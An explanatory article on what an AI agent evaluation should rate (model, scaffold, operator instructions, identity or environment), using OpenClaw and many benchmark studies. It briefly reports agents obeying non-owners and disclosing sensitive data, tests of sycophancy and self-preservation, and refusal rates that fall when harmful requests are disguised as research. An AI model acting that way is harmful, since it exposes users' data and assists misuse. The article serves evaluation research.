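# What to rate when assessing an AI agent: the model, the whole agent, its environment or its assigned identity

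## What a rating of an AI agent can be attached to

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, produces the next step and other software carries it out, for example by sending an email or running a command. Companies, government institutes and academic groups test agents and publish scores for how well they complete tasks or how often they do something harmful. Every score needs a unit of rating, which is the thing the score describes and is expected to stay true of. The unit could be the language model, the finished product built around it, the product in one workplace, or the character somebody wrote for the agent. The same test runs can produce a score for any of these, but a score that is accurate for one may be wrong for another.

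The word "agent" does not specify what is being rated. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition. OpenAI's definition, which they quote, is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. They warn that researchers can test very different systems under the same name.

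*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a corpus of test results from 30 agent benchmarks, defines an agent more narrowly, as one model paired with one scaffold, the software that connects the model to the world. The definition includes the scaffold because the same model can score very differently under different scaffolds. The corpus contains 343 models and 221 scaffolds, combined into 745 distinct agents, about 1% of the 75,803 possible pairs. An agent in the full sense also includes the operator's instructions, which are the goals, rules and permissions written for it by whoever deploys it.

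### The parts of one agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices and reach through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services. It is a good example because most of its parts are files that anyone can open. The project has its own documentation, and Gruber and Hilgert (2026) provide an outside account in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*. They read the source code and compared disk images from before and after each action to see what traces the agent left.

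For rating purposes, "model" means the trained language model at a stated version and reasoning setting, without tools or surrounding software. In OpenClaw, the model is set in a configuration file. The example in OpenClaw's *Configuration* names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the primary model, another company's MiniMax-M2.7 as the fallback if the primary fails, and "low" as the default reasoning level. It also assigns a smaller model to short internal jobs such as writing chat titles, and other models to images. A user can also switch the main model in one chat without changing it in others. One installation may therefore use several models, and a rating of "OpenClaw with Opus 4.6" may include some runs that used MiniMax.

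The scaffold feeds the model its inputs, gives it tools and memory, and turns its outputs into actions. In OpenClaw the central piece is the gateway, a process that runs all the time. When a message arrives from a chat service, the gateway routes it to the right conversation, and the scaffold puts together a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Gruber and Hilgert distinguish tools from skills. Tools are executable actions, such as reading a file or running a shell command. Skills are text files with guidance on how to use the tools for some kind of task, so removing a skill doesn't remove any of the agent's available actions.

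Many sources say "harness" where others say "scaffold", and both words are used loosely. OpenClaw uses "harness" only for the code that provides the low-level loop. Users can choose among several harnesses, and the model's name alone never determines which one runs. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, uses "scaffold" for the text files in the agent's working folder, which most people would call its instructions and identity. So two reports that both describe the scaffold as fixed may have held different things fixed.

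The scaffold also shapes the text the model receives. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software builds a new system prompt (the standing text that precedes the user's message) for every run. It contains guidance on tools, a short reminder not to seek power or get around oversight, and the contents of the files in the working folder. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, it adds guidance written for those models. An evaluator who replaces a GPT-5 model with one from another family therefore changes the prompt too, even if the files stay the same. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives a default limit of 20,000 characters for most of these files, up from 12,000 in an earlier edition of the documentation. Under the older default, a rulebook of 15,000 characters would have lost about a fifth of its length before reaching the model.

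In OpenClaw, the operator's instructions are mainly in a file called AGENTS.md. The default text in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* lists "red lines", which include not sharing private data with people the user did not ask to include, and confirming destructive or irreversible actions that the user did not request. The agent may freely do whatever the user asked for, including sending messages in the user's name, but should ask before taking any public or outbound action that nobody requested. The template also instructs the agent to write the lessons it learns into AGENTS.md, so after a month the rules may differ from the ones the operator installed.

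A rating can also be attached to the assigned identity, meaning the name, role, character and values that somebody has written for the agent. OpenClaw keeps this identity in two files. The *IDENTITY template* has fields for a name, a kind of creature, a "vibe", an emoji and an avatar. The *SOUL.md template* covers values and manner, such as having opinions, trying to solve a problem before asking about it, and behaving like a respectful guest when given access to someone's messages and home. The agent may also rewrite this file, as long as it tells the user.

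OpenClaw's default files only partly separate an agent's rules from its character. The *SOUL.md personality guide* assigns operating rules to AGENTS.md, and voice, stance and style to SOUL.md. But the default SOUL.md also bans leaking private things and asks the agent to check before outbound actions that nobody asked for, which is nearly the rule in AGENTS.md. Someone who replaces SOUL.md to get a funnier assistant therefore also deletes one of two copies of a safety rule, and experimenters who vary the identity file have to account for this. The identity also doesn't reach every part of the system. When the main agent hands a job to a sub-agent, a temporary helper, OpenClaw passes on AGENTS.md but leaves out SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md.

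An agent's environment is everything it acts in: the task, the data, live systems, other agents, the organisation and its oversight. For an OpenClaw user, that means an inbox, a calendar, the other people in a group chat and a computer full of files. According to OpenClaw, tools can reach beyond the working folder to the rest of the machine unless the user turns on a sandbox, an isolated area for running code. Oversight belongs partly to the scaffold and partly to the environment. Gruber and Hilgert describe a mechanism that holds a risky action until a person authorises it. The mechanism is code, so it belongs to the scaffold, but whether the person reads the request before clicking "approve" is part of the environment.

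Memory is the hardest part to classify. The software that stores and retrieves notes is plainly part of the scaffold, but the notes build up during use, and some read like data ("the user lives in Lisbon") while others read like instructions ("always book aisle seats"). However the notes are classified, an agent tested as a fresh installation will have changed after a few weeks of use. A configuration, meaning one exact combination of model, scaffold, instructions, identity and environment, does not last long. For example, Gruber and Hilgert examined version 2026.2.2-3, which kept notes on local tools in a separate file; that file has since become a section of AGENTS.md.

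### Capability and propensity

Scores can measure a capability, which is what a system can do when it tries, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the choice. For example, an OpenClaw agent may have the capability to find and erase a folder. Whether it erases the folder unasked while tidying up, moves it to the recoverable trash, or checks with the user first depends on its propensity. The default AGENTS.md includes a preference for the trash over permanent deletion. This can change the agent's propensity but not its capability, because the command for permanent deletion is still available. Removing the shell tool takes the capability away from the agent, though the model could still write out the command if asked.

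The strength of a rule therefore depends on which layer holds it. OpenClaw describes the safety text in its prompt as advisory and says hard enforcement comes from tool policies, approvals and sandboxing, all of which an operator can turn off. The two families can also diverge in practice. Gruber and Hilgert cite laboratory experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. Neither behavior takes much skill, so a test of skill would be unlikely to cover them.

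Both kinds of test have the same structure, which Krsteski and colleagues define formally. A task is an instruction together with a starting state of the environment, and a rollout, or "trial", is one run of one agent on one task. One or more verifiers, which may be scripts, human judges or other language models, check the rollout, and a scoring rule turns their verdicts into a result. The choice of rule can greatly affect the result. One benchmark of legal work in the corpus has 1,000 tasks and 60,187 verifiers, about 60 per task, and counts a task as done only if the agent passes every check, so an agent that passes 59 checks out of 60 gets the same zero as one that passes none. A propensity test can keep this setup and change only what the verifiers check, such as whether the agent deleted a file without asking.

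### What to fix and what to average over

Running the same configuration twice need not give the same behaviour. Gruber and Hilgert make the point about forensic evidence: the model, the environment and the evolving context jointly determine which tool the agent picks, so identical inputs can leave different traces. It follows that "this agent deletes files without asking" is rarely a plain yes or no. The behaviour of a configuration is a rate, the share of rollouts in which it would occur if someone ran that configuration over and over:

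p(model, scaffold, instructions, identity, environment)

Testers estimate this rate from a limited number of rollouts. If the true rate is 2%, a test of 50 independent rollouts has roughly a 36% chance of showing no misbehaviour.

Even a perfect estimate of p would describe a single configuration, and by the time anyone read it the user might have changed the model or the agent might have edited its own rules. A useful rating has to cover more than that. To get one, the rater fixes some of the five arguments and averages over the others. A rating of a model, for instance, fixes the model and takes

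R(model) = Σ w × p(model, scaffold, instructions, identity, environment)

where the sum runs over the scaffolds, instructions, identities and environments in the test, and the weights w, which add up to 1, determine how much each combination counts. Choosing a unit of rating means choosing what goes inside the brackets on the left. The weights are a further choice, and one that is easy to make by accident. A test suite with 90 coding tasks and 10 email tasks, scored by a simple mean, has weights of 90 to 10 whether or not anybody thought about them.

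An invented example shows how much the choice of what to rate can matter. Two models, A and B, run in the same scaffold with the same instructions and identity. Setting 1 is a private chat with the owner, and setting 2 is a group chat that strangers can join. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent misbehaves.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Average, weighted 50:50 | Average, weighted 90:10 |
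|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 11% | 3.8% |
| Model B | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

With the settings weighted equally, B looks safer. If nine runs in ten take place in private chats, A's rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, less than half of B's, so A looks safer. The two averages are equal when setting 1 makes up two thirds of the runs. The four underlying rates are the same in both comparisons, so the reversal is not a measurement error and more rollouts would not remove it.

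B misbehaves in 8% of runs in either setting, and so under any mixture of the two, while A's 11% is an average that matches neither setting. An operator who uses A only in group chats will see misbehaviour in 20% of runs, and one who uses it only in private will see 2%, so an honest report on A may need to give both rates, each with its setting. The ranking of the two models depends on how the settings are weighted only if A does better in one setting and B in the other. If A's rates were 2% and 7%, A would still behave worse in group chats than in private, but it would beat B under any weighting. How often real agents behave like A is an empirical question, as is the share of the variation that comes from each layer, which reliability formulas can estimate. The same arithmetic applies when the scaffold, the instructions or the identity varies instead of the setting.

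### The four candidates

A rating of an AI agent can be attached to any of four things. Some would rate the model, because one model underlies many agents, and would treat everything around it as conditions to average over. Others would rate the whole agent, because the model, scaffold and operator's instructions act together and changing any one of them can change the result. A third view is to rate the agent in its environment, so that the rating holds only for a stated kind of task, data, company and oversight. A fourth is to rate the assigned identity, because a well-specified character could keep its behaviour recognisably the same even when someone replaces the model underneath.

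## The case for rating the model

The case for rating the model begins with the fact that there are far fewer models than products built on them. One model can sit inside thousands of assistants, coding tools and customer-service agents, so a fault in it can reach all of them at once. The argument predates today's agents. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, the AI Now Institute and more than 50 co-signatories argued that the risks of general-purpose models carry over to whatever companies build on them, and "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". ALLAI's *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), a submission to a consultation on the Act, calls such models "singular points of failure".

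Supporters also point to training, where a model acquires its dispositions and its developer can correct them for every product at once. AI companies often test with this in mind. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies such as sycophancy, self-preservation and helping with misuse. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that Anthropic ran its tests with some safeguards outside the model switched off. This makes sense for studying the model, but much less for learning what a customer will experience.

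Rating every product would also be expensive. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 pairings of model and scaffold on three benchmarks, which took 6,204 scored runs. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once through 63 command-line tasks cost about $290 in one scaffold and about $1,260 in another. At $290 each, running all 75,803 possible pairs in the *Messier* corpus through those tasks once would cost about $22 million. Cheaper models would reduce that cost, but testing each pair with different operator instructions would multiply it.

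Product ratings may go out of date quickly, too. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research showing that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day. In the same research, however, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain in score on a fixed model. If most releases change so little, a product rating could stay accurate through many of them. Model ratings can also last. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the evaluation group METR used new tasks and new testing software to re-estimate how long a task each of 14 models could complete. The results mostly fell within the earlier margins of error.

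The reuse argument shows where a fault may come from, but not how it will appear in each product. In the same EU debate, Tech Policy Press's *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* objected that a developer cannot guarantee its model will stay effective and unbiased once others adapt it. The claim about the application layer is also too strong for agents, since an operator can remove a dangerous tool, such as OpenClaw's shell, whatever the model tends to do.

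Training also involves scaffolds. Liu and Han cite experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the base models varied far less. So some of what a model learns may be specific to the scaffold it was trained with.

### Treating the scaffold as a confound

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that most of what surrounds a model in an agent benchmark is a confound when the aim is to compare models. A confound is something other than the thing under study that differs between two tests and could explain the result. If two models get different scores, the cause may be the models themselves or a difference in the filter, prompt or search engine.

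In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a request can succeed through OpenAI's own service but fail on Microsoft's Azure because of a content filter, which makes the agent look incompetent on the benchmark. In another, a model misplaces a comma in a tool request, and a strict scaffold records a failure while a lenient one repairs the request. System prompts also vary greatly. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard uses about 200 words, mostly on output format, while smolagents, an open-source agent framework, uses more than 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. Zhu and colleagues object to the general guidance on reasoning and planning that a scaffold adds. They accept prompts that the task requires, such as a customer-service persona for a customer-service test.

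They treat changes in the environment the same way. In one demonstration, they asked an agent who was, as of April 2025, the richest billionaire from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The agent correctly answered Zhang Yiming when it used saved web pages. When it used live search, with the same model, prompts and tools, it found an outdated sentence from Wikipedia and answered Zhong Shanshan, although its reasoning was just as sound.

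As a remedy, they propose a shared testing platform. Whoever writes a benchmark supplies the instructions, the tools, an automatic check for success and an environment that testers can reset to a fixed version. The platform handles everything else in the same way for every model: how the software calls the model, stores its history and reads its tool requests. They recommend smolagents as the reference scaffold, partly because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic comparison of models across several benchmarks, has already used it this way. Reports would give correctness, number of steps, token cost and delay separately, and would call one model strictly better only if it did better on all four. The platform would have numbered versions, and nobody would compare scores directly across versions.

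SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, has a "bash only" setting that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a command shell and little else. When version 2 of the scaffold changed how models request actions, the maintainers warned that its results were not necessarily comparable with those of version 1.

Zhu and colleagues compare their platform to a wind tunnel, which fixes the air's density, temperature and speed so that only the wing differs between tests. They use the comparison to answer the objection that standards would stifle innovation, since aircraft makers can still build whatever they like. Companies could likewise keep improving their products, and only comparisons of models would need the fixed scaffold. They also reject the suggestion that ordinary question-and-answer tests are enough, because they argue that agentic skill shows up only over a series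 of actions, for example in how a model recovers from a failed step. They consider existing efforts incomplete. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a single study, and most benchmarks still use their own scaffolds. The testing framework Harbor lets each agent keep its own scaffold, and the Model Context Protocol standardises only the connection to tools.

Two of their replies are more open to challenge. They argue against testing with a leading product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex because each suits its maker's models, so a competitor's score would partly measure how well its model works with software designed for another company's. But a model can also be a poor match for smolagents. They answer the complaint that a sealed test is unrealistic by comparing evaluation to a written examination, and say that a candidate who fails the examination is unlikely to succeed in practice.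 That is an empirical claim, and it is doubtful for agents.

### Is refusal a stable property of the model?

Zhu and colleagues focus mainly on capability. On propensity, *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that behaviour belongs to the model. Ma and colleagues tested how often eight models, since overtaken by newer ones, refuse harmful jobs.

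The benchmark has 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. The harmful tasks have three levels of complexity, based on how many tool calls they need, and three levels of concealment, based on how well the request hides its purpose. An agent might refuse a plain request to find sellers of bomb-making materials, for instance, but run the same search as one step of an "agricultural chemistry research project". The agents had 53 simulated tools, including web search and a command line, so they could do no real harm.

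Ma and colleagues tested each model under two conditions. In the realistic condition, the model had to choose its own tools. In the idealised condition, the test software gave it the correct tool for each step, and it only had to fill in the details. They ran both conditions at two temperature settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. At 0 the model always chooses the most likely word, and at 0.6 it sometimes chooses others. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that five of the models refused.

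| Model | Realistic, temperature 0 | Realistic, 0.6 | Idealised, 0 | Idealised, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 76% | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 44% | 78% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 27% | 70% | 73% |

Within each condition, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro has nearly the same rates at both temperatures. Ma and colleagues infer from this that how an agent responds to harmful requests is a "stable property of the model itself".

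The inference doesn't follow, because a second run at another temperature changes how the software samples the model's words but leaves the scaffold, instructions and environment unchanged. It can show that the rate is steady for one configuration, but it provides no evidence about the rate for any other. Steady totals also don't show that a model refuses the same tasks each time, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out. When Liu and Han reran 45 coding tasks, a typical rerun changed the outcome of about six, but the total never moved by more than three.

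Changing the setting had a much larger effect. Qwen3-Thinking refused 102 of the 375 harmful tasks when it had to choose its tools (the realistic condition) and 263 when the software chose for it (the idealised condition). It refused 1.67% of harmless tasks in both, so it had not simply become more likely to refuse any task. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek-V3.1 refusing about twice as often as Qwen3-Thinking in the realistic condition but less often in the idealised one.

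Complexity had no consistent effect. For many models, refusals went up and down across the three levels, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused more of the most complex tasks than of the simplest. Ma and colleagues suspect that the harder tasks were beyond some agents' ability to plan, and that the agents' failures looked like refusals. If so, part of the apparent caution was incompetence, which a better scaffold might remove. Concealment had a clearer effect, with refusals falling as the purpose became harder to see. Yet the models, when asked beforehand whether the tasks were potentially harmful, put the probability above 99%. Evidently, a model that recognises harm when asked about it may still not refuse during the work. Ma and colleagues themselves write that operational safety is "not an intrinsic property".

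Their data still contain good evidence for the training argument. Qwen3-Instruct and Qwen3-Thinking are the same size and come from the same developer, but differ in their later training. In the realistic condition, the Instruct version refused 47 percentage points more often, a bigger gap than the change of condition produced in any of the eight models. The gap shrank to 24 points in the idealised condition, so even the effect of training depended on the setting. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-Mini also behaved similarly, stopping partway through 57% and 40% of all harmful tasks, while no other model did so in more than 6%. A rating of the model would capture such differences, provided nobody read its percentage as a forecast for every product.

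### A standard scaffold still suits some models better

Zhu and colleagues write that differences in score will reflect the models as long as each design choice is fixed and applied identically. This assumes that a scaffold affects every model alike. Li and colleagues tested this directly by running five models in the same four general-purpose scaffolds. They also ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in those companies' own products. The results below are for two leading models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of difficult command-line work.

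| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5, tasks solved | GPT-6 Astra, tasks solved | Claude's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +8 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −13 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30 |
| The maker's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 | −6 |

A standards committee could reasonably have picked any of the first four, and its choice would have decided which model came first. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands might be luck, since each figure comes from one scored attempt per task. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the 38-point swing between OpenHands and PI. That swing also undermines the examination analogy, because a buyer who saw Claude fail 44 of 63 tasks in PI would not expect it to solve 36 of them in OpenHands.

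Li and colleagues traced some of the differences to small design choices. PI's command shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs across two benchmarks hung on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most commands, so it needs a default less. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. That rule stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was resending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi passed one of those tasks with the same design in two other scaffolds. Time limits and stopping rules are the same for every model, but they penalise only models prone to the matching error.

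A scaffold can also be so helpful that the model hardly matters. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself, and the scoring checked the form of the answer without comparing its contents with the correct records. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script containing no language model scored 96.8. Once Zhang and colleagues had left those decisions to the models and scored the records themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 got 0.974 and Llama-3.3-70B got 0. They derive a minimum condition for reading any score as a fact about a model:

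D_claimed ⊆ D_model

Here D_claimed is the set of decisions that the benchmark is supposed to measure, and D_model is the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. If D_model doesn't include every decision in D_claimed, testers should either return the missing decisions to the model or relabel the score as one for the whole system. The condition favours thin scaffolds, but those can bias results too. The weakest models in the audit had to write out every record themselves, so testers can't tell from their zero scores whether they made bad decisions or just failed to copy the records correctly.

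Conduct may also depend on the match between model and scaffold, though the evidence is thinner. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking conduct rules. In that test, qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model when the scaffold included a reviewer (93.6% of cases) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The test for whether scaffold effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive at best. The kind of failure, which would matter to a bank, can change even when the total does not. In one set of cases in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), switching the model GLM from its own family's scaffold to the neutral Inspect framework cut failures from acting too early from 66% to 29% but raised failures to act at all from 1% to 37%.

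### What a common test can still settle

Someone who accepts all this can still want a common test, because models are harder to compare when each is tested in a different scaffold. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. If a competitor reported 50% from its own product, nobody could tell from these scores which model was better. Testing both models in the same scaffold would at least show which does better in that scaffold.

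Using a single standard scaffold gives it a weight of 1 in the weighted average R(model) and all others a weight of 0. Testers can spread the weight instead. With the four general-purpose scaffolds weighted equally, GPT-6 Astra solves 54% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and Claude Opus 5 solves 41%. If each model is scored on its best scaffold of the four, the gap narrows, with scores of 60% and 57%. The average describes how a model performs in whatever scaffold is at hand, while the best result is closer to its capability. The best result would be a poor measure of a propensity such as leaking data, because it would ignore leaks in the other scaffolds.

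METR's practice is closer to the second approach. It had measured Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple loop called ReAct and GPT-5 in a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe, and preliminary results suggested that each model did better in the scaffold it was given. *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) then tested both models in their makers' products and found no statistically significant difference from METR's scaffolds. So a general scaffold need not put a model at a disadvantage, at least if the tester has some choice of scaffold. Testers could also choose a common scaffold that treats models evenly. *When Agents Fail* (2026) scores each scaffold against the best one observed for each model, and OpenCode scored highest overall and suited all three models about equally well.

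The choice of scaffold matters more when the models are closer in performance. Liu and Han ran seven models on 45 difficult coding tasks in three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 tasks in all three, and the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never solved more than 15, so testing in any one scaffold would have ranked them correctly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview were much closer. Averaged over two runs each, they tied at 23.5 tasks in Claude Code, HY4-Preview led by 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek led by 4.5 in OpenCode.

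## The case for rating the whole agent

A company choosing between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview for coding work will probably run the winner in one scaffold, so it needs to know which model does better there. People who want to rate the whole agent think this situation is normal. Nobody who uses an agent meets the bare model, so they would attach the rating to the combination that does the work, which is the model, the scaffold and the operator's instructions. Such a rating fixes three of the five arguments of p and averages over the other two:

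R(model, scaffold, instructions) = Σ w × p(model, scaffold, instructions, identity, environment)

The sum now covers only the identities and environments in the test. Most benchmark papers use "agent" to mean only a model and its scaffold, so the evidence on capability is mainly about scaffolds. The evidence on instructions comes from research on misconduct.

### Choosing a model and choosing a product

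The position goes back at least to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes two reasons for testing. Model evaluation is for scientific research into which changes to training data or architecture improve a model. Downstream evaluation helps a company decide which system to use in a particular application. The company cares about the price in dollars, while a researcher may prefer to leave prices out because they fall over time and differ between suppliers.

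A benchmark that works well for assessing models can mislead a company choosing an agent. In NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, the model receives the whole book and all the questions at once. This is a reasonable way to test how well a model handles long texts. But readers usually ask questions one at a time, and a model given the whole novel has to process it again for each question. With retrieval, software finds the relevant passages and gives the model only those. Kapoor and colleagues found the two designs about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much in NovelQA's format, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came one by one. A company that relied on the benchmark would badly underestimate how much retrieval could save it.

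They also compared three elaborate coding agents with much simpler ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple agent called the model again if its code failed the example tests, with a little more randomness each time. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, and LATS, one of the elaborate agents, cost more than 50 times as much. A table that listed only model names would not show that difference in cost. The result also suggests that a more complicated scaffold doesn't necessarily make a better agent.

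Another of their cases shows that a scaffold can contain part of the answer. In 2024 an agent called STeP led the ranking on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of six websites, with 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent built by WebArena's creators. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for tasks in the benchmark. To open a user's profile, for instance, the agent added a set ending to the site's web address, a procedure that would fail if the site changed its addresses. The score measured how well STeP performed on those sites, and it would have been a mistake to credit it to the model, which had not worked out the procedures.

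### How much the scaffold changes the score

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares simple tests with agent tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, one open model averaged between 74% and 80% depending on the prompt and temperature setting, a spread that could be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 software repairs, switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI now marks SWE-bench Verified as flawed, so the exact figures are less trustworthy, but faults in the tasks would not obviously explain why the same model did better in one scaffold than another.

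The company that runs the model also matters, because many firms sell access to the same open model. Epoch AI tested several models on the GPQA-Diamond questions through different providers. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 ran on 15 providers and scored around 80% on the best and below 40% on the worst. A low score did not necessarily mean a worse copy of the model, because some providers refused requests or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted a question as failed if the service still returned an error after several attempts, which is not its usual practice. For a user, though, a request that never gets a proper answer has failed whatever the cause. With GPT-OSS, the requested reasoning level never reached Amazon's service, so "low", "medium" and "high" performed identically there, and a report that gave the model's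 version and reasoning setting would have been wrong about what ran.

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ordinary office work on a Mac, provides the clearest case of a scaffold reversing the ranking of two leading models. Its 676 tasks, such as creating a calendar and adding three events to it, cover 25 applications. A script, rather than another model, grades each task by checking the state of the computer at the end. Each agent had at most 50 steps. The simplest scaffold let the model see screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. AgentS3 divides the work among several cooperating agents, and OpenClaw adds a command line, Apple's scripting language and a library of skills. The table gives the share of tasks that five of the models solved in a single attempt.

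| Model | Screen control only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 21.3% | 37.4% | 33.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 6.4% | 13.5% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude by 19 points with screen control alone but trails it by 13 in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 hardly benefits from the richer scaffolds, while Claude nearly doubles its score. InternVL3.5 could not write tool requests in the format OpenClaw requires, so it solved nothing there.

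Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lead mainly to its skills, because the lead largely disappears on tasks that no skill covers. In their figures, however, skills seem to explain only part of Claude's improvement. On tasks without a skill, Claude solved 45.6% in OpenClaw and 16.2% with screen control. This 29-point gain is nearly as large as its 34-point gain on tasks with a skill. Skills seem to explain why OpenClaw beats AgentS3, which has none, but most of Claude's improvement over screen control probably comes from something else, perhaps from having ways to act other than clicking. GPT-5.4, by contrast, did about 12 points worse in OpenClaw than with screen control on the tasks without skills. Settling the matter would require running OpenClaw on the same tasks with its skills removed. Until then, describing an agent as "Claude in OpenClaw" is incomplete without a list of the installed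 skills.

An even larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the organisation's standard scaffold, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% in a "Provider Adapter" scaffold, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

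TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard scaffold at maximum effort. So reasoning effort, which testers normally treat as part of the model, made much less difference than the software around the model. TNW also admits that its launch coverage, like that of others, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been tested in the standard scaffold. Two months before, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how Sol completed all six levels of one game once the scaffold retained its reasoning. At the time, no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first level.

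Someone who prefers to rate models could reply that 99.9% is Astra's true score because the adapter simply lets the model work as its developer intended. That is fair if the question is about capability. But the score would mislead a company whose own software discards the model's reasoning between steps, because the company would be buying an agent closer to the one that scored 62.7%.

Scores on coding benchmarks with harder tasks are also sensitive to the scaffold, but less so. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents write the logic of video games, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 26% of tasks in its worst scaffold and 44% in its best. The paper concludes that comparisons should be between pairs of model and scaffold. *Failure as a Process* (2026) combined seven models with three scaffolds and found pass rates from 19% to 45%. In one of those scaffolds, Terminus2, the rate ranged from 29% to 43% depending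 on the model, so the model mattered too. In all 21 combinations, the main cause of failure was that the agents misused the information they had, so a developer who wanted to fix that fault would not need a separate rating for each combination.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which shares several authors with *AI Agents That Matter*, examines how scaffolds produce these differences on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published results from the original code. Some tasks require a value that appears in a figure. Agents that looked at the figure after running the code cleanly were right 93% of the time, compared with 47% for agents that fell back on the figure after abandoning the original code. The scaffold influences which of these routes an agent takes, and the model determines how well it follows the route. For both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved with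 at least one scaffold, though none of the separate scores would have revealed that. The paper calls the effects of model and scaffold "not cleanly separable", a claim that a formal analysis of variance can test.

### When the scores are close but the agents differ

Not every comparison finds a large effect on scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with nearly the same system prompt and a 15-minute limit.

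| Scaffold | Qwen, solved | MiniMax, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

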